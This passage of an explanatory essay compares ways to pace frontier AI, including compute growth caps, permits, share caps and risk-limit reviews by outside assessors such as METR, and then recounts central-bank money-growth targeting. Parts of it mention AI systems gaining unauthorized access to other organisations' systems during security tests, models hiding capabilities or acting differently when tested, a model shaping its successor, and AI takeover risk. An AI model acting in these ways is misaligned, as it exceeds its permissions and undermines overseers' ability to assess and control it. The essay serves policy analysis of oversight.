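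The planned path allows sudden jumps when developers use less compute than they are allowed. If the company stays at 1 unit in year 1, it can still go to 4 in year 2, a fourfold increase under a rule intended to permit doubling. After three idle years, it could go from 1 to 16 in a single step. Such jumps matter if the rule is meant to give researchers and regulators time to study each generation of models before the next one arrives.

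Counting from last year's figure prevents the jump but penalizes a company for using less than its allowance. The company that stayed at 1 is limited to 2 in year 2 and can never return to the original plan, so it has a reason to use its full allowance every year, even when it has nothing useful to train. The rule also fits badly with how developers work, since a company might train one very large model and then spend a year on smaller ones. The authority could count from the company's largest run to date, which would stop the limit from falling after such a year, but the company would still lose the growth it had skipped.

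A rule could let companies carry over part of their unused allowance. For example, the limit could be the planned path or three times last year's figure, whichever is lower. The company that stayed at 1 could then use 3 units in year 2 and 8 in year 3, when it would be back on the plan. The company that used 3 would be limited to 4, so base drift couldn't occur. Companies would still have a small incentive to use their full allowance, since one that used its 2 units in year 1 could go to 4 in year 2 rather than 3. The multiple has to be larger than the permitted yearly growth factor, or a company that falls behind can never catch up.

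A cap that follows a planned path still needs a separate remedy for overshooting, because the company that used 3 units instead of 2 keeps the larger model it trained. The authority could subtract the excess from the next allowance, giving the company 3 units in year 2 instead of 4, or fine it more than a year's lead is worth. How well subtraction works depends on what the rule covers. A company that exceeds a limit on training compute can train a smaller model the next year, but one that exceeds a limit on its stock of chips has to switch some off or sell them.

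### One limit for everyone or one for each company

An industry-wide rule can give each company its own limit or set one limit for all of them, and the choice greatly affects competition.

If three companies' largest training runs are 8, 4 and 1 units, and each company may double its own figure every year, after three years they may use 64, 32 and 8. The smallest company is still an eighth of the leader's size, and it can overtake only if the leader leaves some of its allowance unused. A new company starts from zero, so doubling would give it no allowance at all. The authority would need to give newcomers a starting allowance, and the size of that allowance would determine how many companies could ever reach the frontier. If the authority also bases each cap on the company's largest run in the previous year, a small company that skips one year falls further behind for good.

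If a single rising limit on run size applied to the whole industry, any of the three companies could train a model of 16 units next year. The smallest could grow sixteenfold while the leader doubled. The frontier would move no faster than under separate limits, but more companies could reach it. *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* uses this design, since its limit applies to every model.

If each year's limit is based on the previous year's figure, a single path also gives developers less reason to exceed the limit. If the leader trains a model of 24 units when the limit is 16, next year's limit rises as much for its rivals as for the leader.

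The drawback of a common limit is that total compute can grow much faster. The three companies start with a total of 13 units. Separate limits would hold them to 26 next year, while the common limit would let each use 16, for a total of 48. The faster growth is acceptable if the danger comes from the single most capable model. If the danger comes from the number of projects that can build such a model, an authority would also want to limit the total, and would then need a way to divide it among companies.

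### Permits in Plan A

Tradable permits are one way to divide a total among companies. The authority decides how much compute the industry may add in a year and issues that many permits, and a company needs one for each unit it adds. Companies that value compute most buy permits from the others. Several governments already limit carbon emissions this way, through cap-and-trade. A small company with a good use for compute can outbid a larger one, so the ranking of companies can change. However, a rich company could buy most of the permits unless the authority limits how many it may hold.

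The most detailed version for AI is in *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. The project recommends the main storyline, Plan A, but does not expect it to happen. In Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, which delays it from 2030 to 2040. Growth caps play only a supporting part, since the deal mostly slows the improvement of algorithms while compute keeps growing quickly.

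In a July 2026 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, co-author Daniel Kokotajlo said the caps aren't among the plan's core principles. In the plan's story, governments limit new compute and robots in the early 2030s because AI systems and robots can do so much work that the economy grows explosively, and they worry that such fast growth will destabilise their societies. The growth cap in Plan A is therefore mainly an economic measure, while the 0.2 OOM target was meant to hold back the models themselves.

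Accounts of the plan give the permitted growth as fourfold or twofold a year, but the two figures refer to different things. The fourfold figure is the cap on growth in the production of compute and robots in the early 2030s. The twofold figure is Kokotajlo's, and from the context he was talking about the economy. The permits "effectively" hold economic growth to about one doubling a year, and the scenario has output growing slightly less than that, by about 85% a year in 2032 and 2033.

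Fourfold growth does not last either. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, quotes figures for the total stock of compute from a supplement to the scenario. The stock grows about fivefold a year (0.7 OOM) from 2030 to 2033. From 2034 to 2040 it grows by 26% to 100% a year (0.1 to 0.3 OOM), so it also at most doubles each year.

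The American limit for 2032 is 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents, about 3,000 times the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Demand is so strong that even at this limit a permit for one robot costs around $200,000. Antoine Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* explains that governments auction the permits and pay the proceeds to citizens as a dividend. Kokotajlo counts the revenue as a benefit of the design, because by the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans in the scenario have jobs.

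The permits might eventually have to cover ordinary electronics. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the plan's drafters worry that someone could gather enough consumer chips for a secret AI project if their production roughly doubled from today's level. Governments could then require permits for consumer chips, have manufacturers redesign them so that they can't train AI, or exempt the redesigned chips and cap the rest.

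### Dividing the limit between countries

Auctions can divide a national total among companies, but countries' totals have to come first. Setting them may be the hardest part of Plan A to negotiate, because there is no obvious way to divide the total among countries.

If each country starts from what it has and grows at the same rate, their shares never change, just as with the three companies. The United States has far more AI compute than China, so this rule would favor the United States on chips, but it would favor China on robots, where China is ahead. Allocating by population would give China about four times the American allowance. Each side would prefer different principles for different items, and a long argument over shares could hold up the rest of the deal.

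The shares of compute change over the course of the scenario. Forethought reports that the United States, China and the rest of the world hold 80%, 8% and 12% of compute before the deal, and 35%, 20% and 45% in 2040, while total compute grows about 10,000-fold. If that growth is spread over ten years, compute multiplies by roughly 2.3 a year in the United States, 2.8 in China and 2.9 elsewhere. Although these rates are fairly similar, they cut the American lead over China from ten to one to less than two to one.

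One of Plan A's stated aims is to spread AI across more countries and companies, so that a few people don't control the best systems. Forethought replies that China would be much better placed to win if the deal collapsed and a race began. Plan A tries to prevent this by letting each side destroy the other's newer data centers, which would return the ratio to about ten to one. Forethought doubts that a government would do so, and wants to see variants that keep today's balance between the two countries.

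### Capping a share of compute instead

In November 2026, Larsen and Dean, who helped write the scenario, proposed a simpler near-term limit in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026). Companies would disclose how they divide their compute among uses, and an independent auditor would check the figures. Companies would then move compute from research that makes models more capable to serving customers and safety work. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay the start of self-accelerating AI research by one year. They consider this too little on its own and would use the year to put a stronger policy in place.

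A share cap needs no base year or growth forecast. It also leaves companies free to buy chips, and OpenAI's experience suggests they will find uses for them. When OpenAI restricted some of its training in the summer of 2026, it moved the compute to other work, according to The Next Web.

But a cap of 15% of total compute allows more capabilities research as the total grows. In one of Larsen and Dean's illustrations, a company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research. Cutting that share to 15% reduces the amount by a factor of about 4.3. If the company's total compute grows fourfold a year, as OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025, capabilities research returns to its original amount after slightly more than a year, which is close to the delay they estimate. If the total could grow by only 58% a year, this would take a little over three years.

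## What does case-by-case review offer instead of a number?

Fixed thresholds and growth caps both use compute as a stand-in for danger. In a case-by-case review, an authority tries to judge the danger directly. A company explains why its next step is safe, outside experts test the explanation, and the authority permits, delays or refuses the step. None of the four laws with compute triggers requires a developer to get this kind of permission before training.

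### How a review would run

The company would normally submit a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Anthropic already publishes something close to this in its *Risk Report* (2026), where the part on misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) makes eight main claims. Two of them are that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe, unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely. The evidence for the second includes Anthropic's experience with earlier models and its tests of the current ones.

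A reviewer can challenge such claims one at a time. Test results are weaker evidence if a model can hide its abilities or behaves better when it recognises a test, and Anthropic lists both possibilities among the report's limitations. None of the eight claims is about how much compute the models took.

Outside assessors then need to see the evidence. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or reveal commercial secrets such as compute figures. METR's staff can read that material and publish their conclusions. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto the reports.

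Companies have tried the first two steps voluntarily, but no outside assessor can yet refuse anything. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, wants to change that. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* lists five principles for legislation, three of which describe a review. A company would have to complete a risk assessment each time it starts training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or third parties they license, would test the models for risks such as help with biological weapons and loss of human control. Every frontier company would also have to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. The other two principles limit the speed of progress, for example through a waiting period before a new model may help build its successors.

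The government could block a model's training or internal use as well as its release, according to passages quoted in Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026). This goes further than US officials did in the summer of 2026, when they held up finished models. A dangerous model could do harm inside the company before anyone applied to release it.

OpenAI took a similar position two months earlier. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, asked governments to agree on shared "safety bars" for when and how development should slow or stop. He wrote that if a company can't meet a bar without slowing the growth of capabilities, meeting the bar should come first. He does not say how high any bar would be. He also wants Congress to require independent assessment of the handful of laboratories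 at the frontier.

### Where 1% a month comes from

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2040*, suggested a level. In early August 2026, its *How to pace the US frontier* set out four options for the United States, starting with a temporary pause and ending with a limit on assessed risk. The project thinks the risk limit would be the best of the four if the government ran it well, but also the hardest to run.

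The government would appoint several outside assessors and give each of them employee-level access to every frontier company. For a coming period, such as the next month, each assessor would estimate the probability that a company's operations cause an existential catastrophe, such as AI systems permanently taking control from humans. The estimates have to look ahead because nobody could undo the catastrophe afterwards. The government would then average the estimates, giving each assessor the same weight for every company, and each company would have to keep its average below the limit.

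Suppose three assessors with equal weights estimate a company's risk for next month at 0.4%, 0.6% and 2.3%. The average is 1.1%, so under a 1% limit the company must act, even though two of the three estimates were below the limit.

The project gives "less than 1% existential risk per month" as an example of a risk limit. It assumes that, at full speed, the three companies at the frontier would take 18 months to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top human experts at almost all mental work. A race at that speed would carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. With a risk limit, the United States could reduce that chance to about 40% and still stay ahead of China.

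Three companies over 18 months make 54 company-months. Spreading 40% evenly over them gives 0.74% each. That slightly understates the figure, because a catastrophe can happen only once, and the exact monthly risk r solves

(1 − r)^54 = 0.6

which gives r ≈ 0.94%, or roughly 1%. The same calculation for the 75% race gives about 2.5%, so the limit would make companies cut their monthly risk by more than 60%. The project expects the early months to be safer than the later ones, and would therefore set the maximum for any single month above the average.

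The calculation uses the time a full-speed race would take, but companies under a limit would go slower. If the same stretch took 30 months, a risk of 1% a month from each of three companies would add up to about 60%. To keep the total at 40%, the government would have to lower the limit to about 0.6% a month. A fourth company would also raise the total, as newcomers do under per-company growth caps.

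The project calls its own 1% figure "enormously high" and compares it with the US aviation regulator's limit for catastrophic failures, one in a billion per flight-hour. Spread over the hours in a month, 1% is about 14,000 times that limit. The project chose the target by asking what the United States could achieve if China did not regulate, and would tighten it if China did.

A 1% limit is also a preset number, but each assessor has to use discretion to turn evidence about training methods, security and monitoring into a probability.

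### What a FLOP count leaves out

The best argument for case-by-case review is that two training runs of the same size can differ greatly in danger. Suppose a company finds a safer way to build AI that needs ten times as much compute to reach the same capability. Under a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP, it can reach only the capability that a careless rival reaches with 10^26, so it has a reason to drop the safer method. Under a risk limit, the safer method lowers the company's assessed risk and may allow it to continue. The AI Futures Project expects that companies would then have a reason to adopt such methods together, since each would get a better risk assessment.

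The same goes for cheaper precautions. A company could lower its estimate by keeping its models' reasoning readable, paying for AI systems that watch other AI systems, or giving a named person the power to withdraw a model. If staff catch a model trying to shape its successor to its own ends, slowing down helps a little, but they need to take that model out of use until they have a fix. A reviewer can require this, but a compute cap doesn't address it.

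Review can also time the delay for when it is most useful. The project's modelling suggests that if companies hold research to a constant share of compute, they gain most of the extra time while AI is still fairly weak. The project would prefer to have that time later, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI systems can do more of the safety research. An assessor could be lenient in the early months and strict in the later ones. Assessors could also examine models below any compute threshold.

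There is some evidence that outside scrutiny turns up things a company has missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got unauthorized access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic found three by scanning about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did). It found the fourth in August, only because it came across a set of transcripts the scan had skipped while collecting transcripts to share with METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

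The fourth incident happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. By August, Anthropic had published a risk report covering that model, and METR had reviewed the part about a different risk, automated research. Even so, the episode is a warning about how long relevant evidence can go unread in a company's files.

### What METR could establish

METR's reviews of Anthropic come closest so far to testing what assessors can know. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report arguing that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, and did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion.

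In October METR reviewed the misalignment part of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their work "relatively lightweight" in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and had agreed to this before Anthropic offered METR wider access. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its own conclusions.

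Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low as of July. They thought so mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do that much damage. They gave less credit to the safeguards and the alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

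The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led the reviewers to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. But they could not examine the models or the training data themselves, so they could judge how well Anthropic's argument held together but had to trust much of the evidence. The reassurance from their review is also temporary. If the models are safe mostly because they are weak, each more capable model needs a new argument.

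METR could say more in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, because Anthropic shared a private version of the report and a large amount of other unpublished data. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An authority that relied on the company's own assessment could have missed that possibility.

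None of this would be enough to apply a limit of 1% a month. The AI Futures Project points out that METR's earlier assessment of several companies contains no numerical estimates of risk, so "low" could mean 0.01% or 0.9%. The outcome of a review also depends on who has to prove what. On the evidence in the October review, an authority that acts on the best guess would have let Anthropic continue, while one that requires a company to rule out misalignment with confidence would have stopped it.

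### Assessors without a method

More access might not solve this. Ajeya Cotra of METR writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. A company can report good scores on alignment benchmarks, but its training may simply have taught the model to do well on them. She thinks it is hard to bound the risk confidently even over a few months, the period over which the AI Futures Project wants a percentage, because nobody knows whether AI research will suddenly speed up.

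Experience won't calibrate the assessors quickly either. If the true risk of a catastrophe were 1% per company-month, three companies would get through 18 months without one about 58% of the time. If it were 2.5%, they would still do so about a quarter of the time. Eighteen months without a catastrophe would therefore be weak evidence that an assessor's estimates had been right.

Cotra proposes collecting evidence before trying to certify anything. She thinks company claims are currently too vague to verify, so outside investigators should form their own hypotheses and publish as much of the underlying data as they can. Rival companies could then copy what works, and scientists with no stake in the industry could check the assessors' reasoning. This approach is limited because some of the most useful evidence is what companies most want to keep secret.

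### Who pays the assessors?

Assessors also have to resist the people they assess, who will press them to find that the risk is low. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that embedded evaluators can. Amodei had compared them with the supervisors that governments place inside banks, and Karpf replies that those supervisors are there because the law requires it and banks fear the fines. He asks who would pay the evaluators, and how much. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, so an evaluator with the same skills and a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for one. He thinks the closer parallel is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

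*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) makes the case against METR in particular. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw, and that METR has too few people and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away.

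METR's criticisms of Anthropic are evidence that METR isn't simply a friendly auditor. But METR lacked authority over Anthropic, which was free to carry on after each review. Amodei's November principles, which came after both critiques, would make evaluation mandatory and let the government block a model. By then he was also writing that nobody should trust self-regulation as "a complete solution".

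Anthropic had earlier proposed some protection against biased assessors. According to The Decoder, its June 2026 policy framework would require companies to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them, and a system of ratings and assignments would stop them from shopping for the most lenient evaluator. The choice of assessors matters a great deal when their estimates are averaged. In the example above, if the company could replace the assessor who said 2.3% with one who said 0.8%, its average would fall to 0.6% and it could continue without making anything safer.

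Companies can also influence a review system by helping to write the law that creates it. A draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices leaked in October. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said policymakers had wanted to see what its framework would look like as a bill. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) called the terms unacceptable even as a compromise.

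### Who decides?

Karpf's main question is who should set the pace, and he does not want it to be the industry. Giving the decision to a government with real power would make capture by companies less likely but abuse by the government more dangerous. The AI Futures Project admits that its risk limit is more vulnerable to such abuse than a compute limit. Officials can't easily use a uniform compute cap against a company they dislike, and if they let a favored company exceed it, there may be records of it. Bias in a risk estimate is very hard to prove because the estimate is a judgment.

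Amodei wants decisions to block a model to follow a "well-defined administrative process" so that they aren't arbitrary or secret. Published criteria and a right of appeal would help against an official who ignores the evidence, but much less against one who quietly pressures an assessor to report 1.1% when the honest estimate is 0.9%.

When countries disagree about a case, there may be no authority to appeal to. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the AI Futures Project wrote only half of an agreement. The project's Plan A lets the United States and China see each other's compute and gives them the means to destroy it, but it has almost nothing on how they would decide which uses to forbid. In the scenario's example from 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after its release. Chinese regulators think this is fine and American regulators want to ban it,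 and the two presidents threaten each other by phone until they agree on a ban.

The critic objects that countries sign agreements to settle disputes by some means other than raw bargaining power, as with the World Trade Organization's dispute procedure. The project may have left out a comparable procedure deliberately, since any that suited Washington would tend not to suit Beijing. The project replied that it had debated how much structure to include and would gladly adopt a better procedure if someone proposed one. It thinks that open research and a mutual threat, with governments handling disputes as they arise, would still be a large improvement on the present.

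The critic was not persuaded, and noted that nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can show both sides whether missiles are in the air. Under Plan A, a panel of experts would raise the alarm, and experts on AI risk often disagree.

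## What happened when central banks tried growth-rate rules?

Economists argued over whether to run monetary policy by rules or by official judgment long before anyone proposed limiting compute. West Germany, Switzerland and the United States began announcing yearly growth targets for their money supplies between the end of 1974 and the spring of 1975. Germany and Switzerland kept announcing them until the end of the 1990s. In the United States, the targets stopped guiding policy after little more than a decade, although the law that required them stayed in force.

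### Milton Friedman's rule

The proposal came from the American economist Milton Friedman. In the late 1940s he had wanted the government's budget to expand or shrink the money supply to keep the economy at full employment. Lothian and Tavlas (2016) trace how his work on the history of money with his colleague Anna Schwartz, up to 1958, led him to favor a growth rule instead.

In *The Role of Monetary Policy* (1968), Friedman asked the central bank to commit publicly to a steady growth rate for the money stock. He suggested 3% to 5% a year for currency plus all commercial bank deposits. He cared less about the exact rate than about having a known one, and he was almost as flexible about which measure of money the bank used, as long as it chose one.

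His main reason was that a central bank's actions affect the economy six to fifteen months later, but officials react to today's conditions, so they push too hard and for too long. Friedman's example was 1966, when the Federal Reserve (the US central bank, or Fed) tightened policy at least a year late and then too sharply, and by the end of the year had eased too much. He also believed that nobody knew enough to spot small disturbances in time or to predict what a response would do, and that even well-meaning officials would give in to political pressure for actions that helped at first and did damage later.

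Milton Friedman would have preferred to target the price level, since the goal was stable prices. But a central bank influences prices only indirectly and after a long delay, while it can control the quantity of money fairly closely. OpenAI's two 2023 proposals, one to limit growth in compute and the other to limit growth in capability, involve a similar tradeoff, because compute is easier to control but capability is closer to what people care about.

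Walter Heller, who had been President Kennedy's chief economic adviser, thought a fixed rate of money growth was reckless. "Let's not lock the steering gear into place," he said in a debate with Friedman that the economist Robert Hetzel recounts, since everyone knew the road ahead had turns. Friedman also expected shocks to continue, but he was content to let the price system handle them and wanted the central bank to stop adding its own.

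### Why the rule needs a predictable velocity

The link between money and prices is the equation of exchange:

MV = PY

M is the stock of money, P is the price level and Y is the amount of goods and services the economy produces in a year. V is velocity, the number of times the average dollar is spent on that output in a year. A country with $500 billion of money that produces $3 trillion of goods and services a year has a velocity of six. The equation is always true because V is whatever number makes the two sides equal.

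In yearly growth rates it becomes, approximately:

inflation = money growth + velocity growth − output growth

Suppose money grows by 4% a year and output by 3%. If velocity stays the same, inflation is 1%. If velocity rises by 3%, inflation is 4%. If velocity falls by 4%, total spending doesn't grow, and either prices fall by 3% or output grows by less than 3%.

Velocity doesn't have to be constant, because a central bank that knows it will rise by 3% every year can set money growth three points lower. Friedman thought this would work because he judged people's demand for money to be highly stable, apart from the effects of monetary policy itself.

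Georg Rich of the Swiss National Bank later gave a more exact condition in *Swiss and United States Monetary Policy* (1987). A steady-growth rule can bring inflation down to a chosen trend if velocity returns to its own trend after each disturbance. If a disturbance shifts velocity permanently, the errors accumulate year after year, much as they do under base drift. Rich cites evidence that disturbances to US velocity had been permanent since the early 1960s.

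### The United States, 1975 to 1993

In 1975 a congressional resolution required the Fed to announce growth targets for money and report on whether it had met them. The Fed set ranges for several measures of money at once. The narrowest, M1, is roughly currency plus checking accounts, and M2 adds savings accounts and similar deposits. *A Price Target for U.S. Monetary Policy?* (Friedman and Kuttner, 1996) reports that the first range for M1 was 5% to 7.5% for the year from March 1975. The Fed moved the starting point forward in June and again every quarter until the end of 1978.

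Benjamin Friedman and Kenneth Kuttner tested whether these targets had any effect. They estimated how the Fed's main interest rate responded to inflation and unemployment, then checked whether it also responded when M1 strayed from its target. They found no sign that it did for the first two years or so. Inflation meanwhile climbed to more than 13% in 1979.

In October 1979, under its new chairman Paul Volcker, the Fed stopped setting an interest rate. It instead targeted the quantity of reserves that banks held without borrowing them from the Fed, and let interest rates adjust. The rate at which banks lend to each other overnight rose to almost 14% by the end of the year and passed 20% in early 1981. Rich points out that the Fed knew interest rates had to rise a lot but not by how much, and a money target spared it from having to choose the number.

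For the next three years the targets did guide policy. Friedman and Kuttner estimate that when M1 was 1% above its target, the Fed's interest rate was about 1.5 percentage points higher than inflation and unemployment would explain. At other times the effect was 0.3 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Inflation fell by almost ten points, to a little over 4% at the end of 1982, and did not return to its earlier level after the targets stopped guiding policy.

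Even so, few monetarists (the economists who shared Milton Friedman's emphasis on money) considered this a test of their ideas. The Fed had several targets rather than one, and it dropped the new procedure in 1982.

### What counted as money

By then it was no longer clear what the targets measured. Bernanke (2006), in *Monetary Aggregates and Monetary Policy at the Federal Reserve*, a speech he gave as Fed chairman, blames this mainly on deregulation and financial innovation. The trouble began in the mid-1970s, just as the Fed was starting to announce targets, when M1 grew more slowly than the standard equations predicted. Economists called this "the case of the missing money".

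In the early 1980s banks introduced new kinds of account, including the NOW account, which paid interest like a savings account but let customers write what were in effect checks. A dollar that moved from savings into a NOW account became part of M1, even if its owner had no plan to spend it. For 1980 and 1981 the Fed set separate targets for two versions of M1, M1-A and M1-B, and in 1982 it renamed M1-B as M1.

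The broader measures changed too. In 1971 the Fed published five definitions of money, M1 to M5. It dropped the last two in a 1980 overhaul, and Bernanke notes that the 2006 definition of M2 was roughly the 1971 definition of M3. *A historical perspective on the Federal Reserve's monetary aggregates*, a 1994 working paper, advises users of the series to be cautious because of the many changes in definitions, data sources and revision methods.

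The upward trend in velocity, the yearly output per dollar of M1, ended at about the same time. In Federal Reserve data, velocity rose from about $5 in 1970 to about $7.50 in 1981, or roughly 3.5% a year. A central bank that expected this to continue would have planned for about $9 by the end of 1986, but the actual figure was about $6.50. If M1 had grown exactly as planned, total spending would have been more than a quarter below the intended level. Velocity would have moved somewhat differently under a stricter policy, but an error of that size would have been far larger than a target range two or three percentage points wide.

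The Fed did not stick to the plan, which is probably why the 1980s turned out well. M1 grew by more than 10% in 1983, which would normally have led to much higher inflation, but inflation stayed between 3% and 4% until 1985.

Friedman and Kuttner also measured how much M1 helped to predict prices two years ahead. Someone doing the calculation in early 1975 would have found that M1 accounted for about 14% of the variation in prices. That share rose quickly in the following years, then collapsed in the early 1980s and became negligible. The evidence for the rule was therefore strongest shortly before the rule stopped working, and a government looking only at past data would have had no warning.

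The Fed stopped setting targets for M1 in 1987 and relied more on M2. Its staff built a model that used M2 to predict long-run inflation, and the model made the front page of the New York Times in 1989. Then M2 began to grow much more slowly than expected, and without manual corrections the model would have predicted falling prices for 1991 and 1992. In 1993 the Fed acknowledged that it had "downgraded" its remaining targets.

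Congress still required the Fed to report growth ranges, so it continued to do so but avoided the word "target". Friedman and Kuttner point to a chart in one of its reports that compared the "actual range" with the "actual level". The requirement lapsed in 2000, and the Fed then stopped setting ranges.

### Germany and Switzerland

Germany's Bundesbank and the Swiss National Bank missed their targets often, sometimes by a lot. The table covers the first eight years of targets at each bank. The German figures are for a measure called the central bank money stock, and the Swiss figures are for M1 until 1978 and then for the monetary base, which is currency plus banks' deposits at the central bank.

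| Year | German target (%) | German money growth (%) | German inflation (%) | Swiss target (%) | Swiss money growth (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1975 | 8 | 10.1 | 5.9 | 6 | 4.4 |
| 1976 | 8 | 9.2 | 4.2 | 6 | 7.7 |
| 1977 | 8 | 9.0 | 3.8 | 5 | 5.5 |
| 1978 | 8 | 11.4 | 2.7 | 5 | 16.2 |
| 1979 | 6–9 | 6.3 | 4.1 | none | – |
| 1980 | 5–8 | 4.9 | 5.4 | 4 | −0.6 |
| 1981 | 4–7 | 3.5 | 6.3 | 4 | −0.5 |
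| 1982 | 4–7 | 6.0 | 5.3 | 3 | 2.6 |

The German numbers come from *Opting Out of the Great Inflation* (Beyer, Gaspar and colleagues, 2013), which counts the Bundesbank as hitting its money-growth target in 13 of the 24 years to 1998. That count is generous because it includes 1981, when money grew more slowly than the bottom of the target range. German inflation still averaged 4.8% a year between 1974 and 1982, against 9% in the United States.

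#### How the Bundesbank used its targets

The Bundesbank calculated each money-growth target from the equation of exchange. It added the inflation it would accept to the expected growth in the economy's productive capacity, then subtracted the expected trend change in velocity. For example, if it would accept 2% inflation and expected capacity to grow by 2.5% and velocity to fall by 0.5%, the target would be 5%. Each target therefore included an inflation goal. Until 1984 that goal was the rate the bank considered "unavoidable", which it always set below the current rate, and after that it was 2%.

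The bank published its target largely to influence wage negotiations. In 1974 unions and employers had ignored its warnings and agreed on large pay rises, and both unemployment and inflation went up. By publishing the target, the bank told them how much inflation it intended to finance.

The bank also broke its targets on purpose. In 1977 the economy was weak and the German mark was rising fast, so the bank let money grow faster than its target and explained why. *German Monetary Targeting* (1997), a study in the New York Fed's policy review, describes the targets less as a binding rule than as a framework for explaining policy, because they obliged the bank to account for every departure. The study calls Germany a "hybrid" that had more in common with countries that target inflation directly.

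Why inflation stayed low is still disputed. Beyer and colleagues stress the bank's legal independence and a public that had lost most of its savings in 1923 and again in 1948. When Chancellor Konrad Adenauer attacked an interest-rate rise in 1956, the press and the public sided with the central bank. Beyer and colleagues also argue that the money targets worked as a commitment, because they made the bank keep responding to past errors instead of starting afresh each year.

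Benjamin Friedman doubts that their evidence shows this. His comment on the study (2013) points out that most of their tests would give the same result for a bank that looked only at inflation and output. He did find, as others had, that German interest rates responded when money strayed from its target, but that doesn't prove the targets kept inflation down. *What Does the Bundesbank Target?* finds that, for a given inflation forecast, policy responded very little to forecasts of money growth. The Bundesbank's independence and consistent aim seem to explain more of the German record than the money target does. Friedman adds that low inflation had a drawback, because German unemployment went from well below the American rate to well above it.

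#### The Swiss exception of 1978

The Swiss took the rule more seriously, and their worst miss came when they deliberately suspended it. In the summer of 1978 the Swiss franc rose so far that exporters faced ruin. The National Bank set a minimum price for the German mark in francs and created as many francs as it needed to maintain that price, so M1 grew by 16.2% against a target of 5%. The bank set no target for 1979 and then returned to the rule.

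Rich (2024), in *The Genesis and Performance of Swiss Monetary Targeting*, writes that the bank did not consider this a breach. When it adopted targets at the end of 1974, it had said that extreme movements in the exchange rate could override them. The exception still led to higher inflation, which had fallen from over 10% in 1974 to about 1% in 1978 and was back above 7% in 1981. The bank's economists had pressed to withdraw the extra money faster than its board would accept.

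Rich blames the rule as well. When the economy speeds up, people need more money, and if the money supply grows at a fixed rate, interest rates rise and slow the economy down. In Switzerland this effect was too weak to stop the inflation of 1980 and 1981. At the end of 1990 the bank switched to five-year paths, which it could deviate from, but it had no way of deciding by how much. To decide that, it needed inflation forecasts several years ahead, and once it had them, the money target added little. The bank dropped the target at the end of 1999.

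Swiss velocity varied much more than American velocity between 1960 and 1986, but it moved with interest rates in a fairly stable way, so the Swiss National Bank could allow for the changes. There was no dependable explanation for the smaller swings in American velocity.

### Goodhart's law and the Lucas critique

Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, gave the best-known account of why such relationships fail. In 1975 he wrote that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, came later and is much broader. Goodhart was writing about correlations. A central bank notices that money and spending move together, tries to control spending by restricting money, and finds that banks and their customers have switched to substitutes.

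In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas made the related point that a relationship measured under one policy may not hold under another, because people's behavior depends on the policy they expect. High inflation, for example, encourages people to keep little cash and spend it quickly. If a new policy ends the inflation, they hold more cash and velocity falls, so the policy changes the number its designers relied on. Rich finds that movements in interest rates explain at least part of the rise in US velocity in the 1970s and its fall in the 1980s.

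Neither idea fully explains the American failure. The "missing money" appeared when the Fed was barely acting on its targets, so the targets put little pressure on the link between money and the economy. Bernanke thinks Goodhart's and Lucas's point applies less to the United States than to some other countries, because the Fed never systematically exploited that link, except perhaps from 1979 to 1982. Banks would have invented new accounts anyway, to get around older regulations and use better technology. A measure can become unreliable even if nobody is trying to evade the rule that uses it.

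### What replaced money targets

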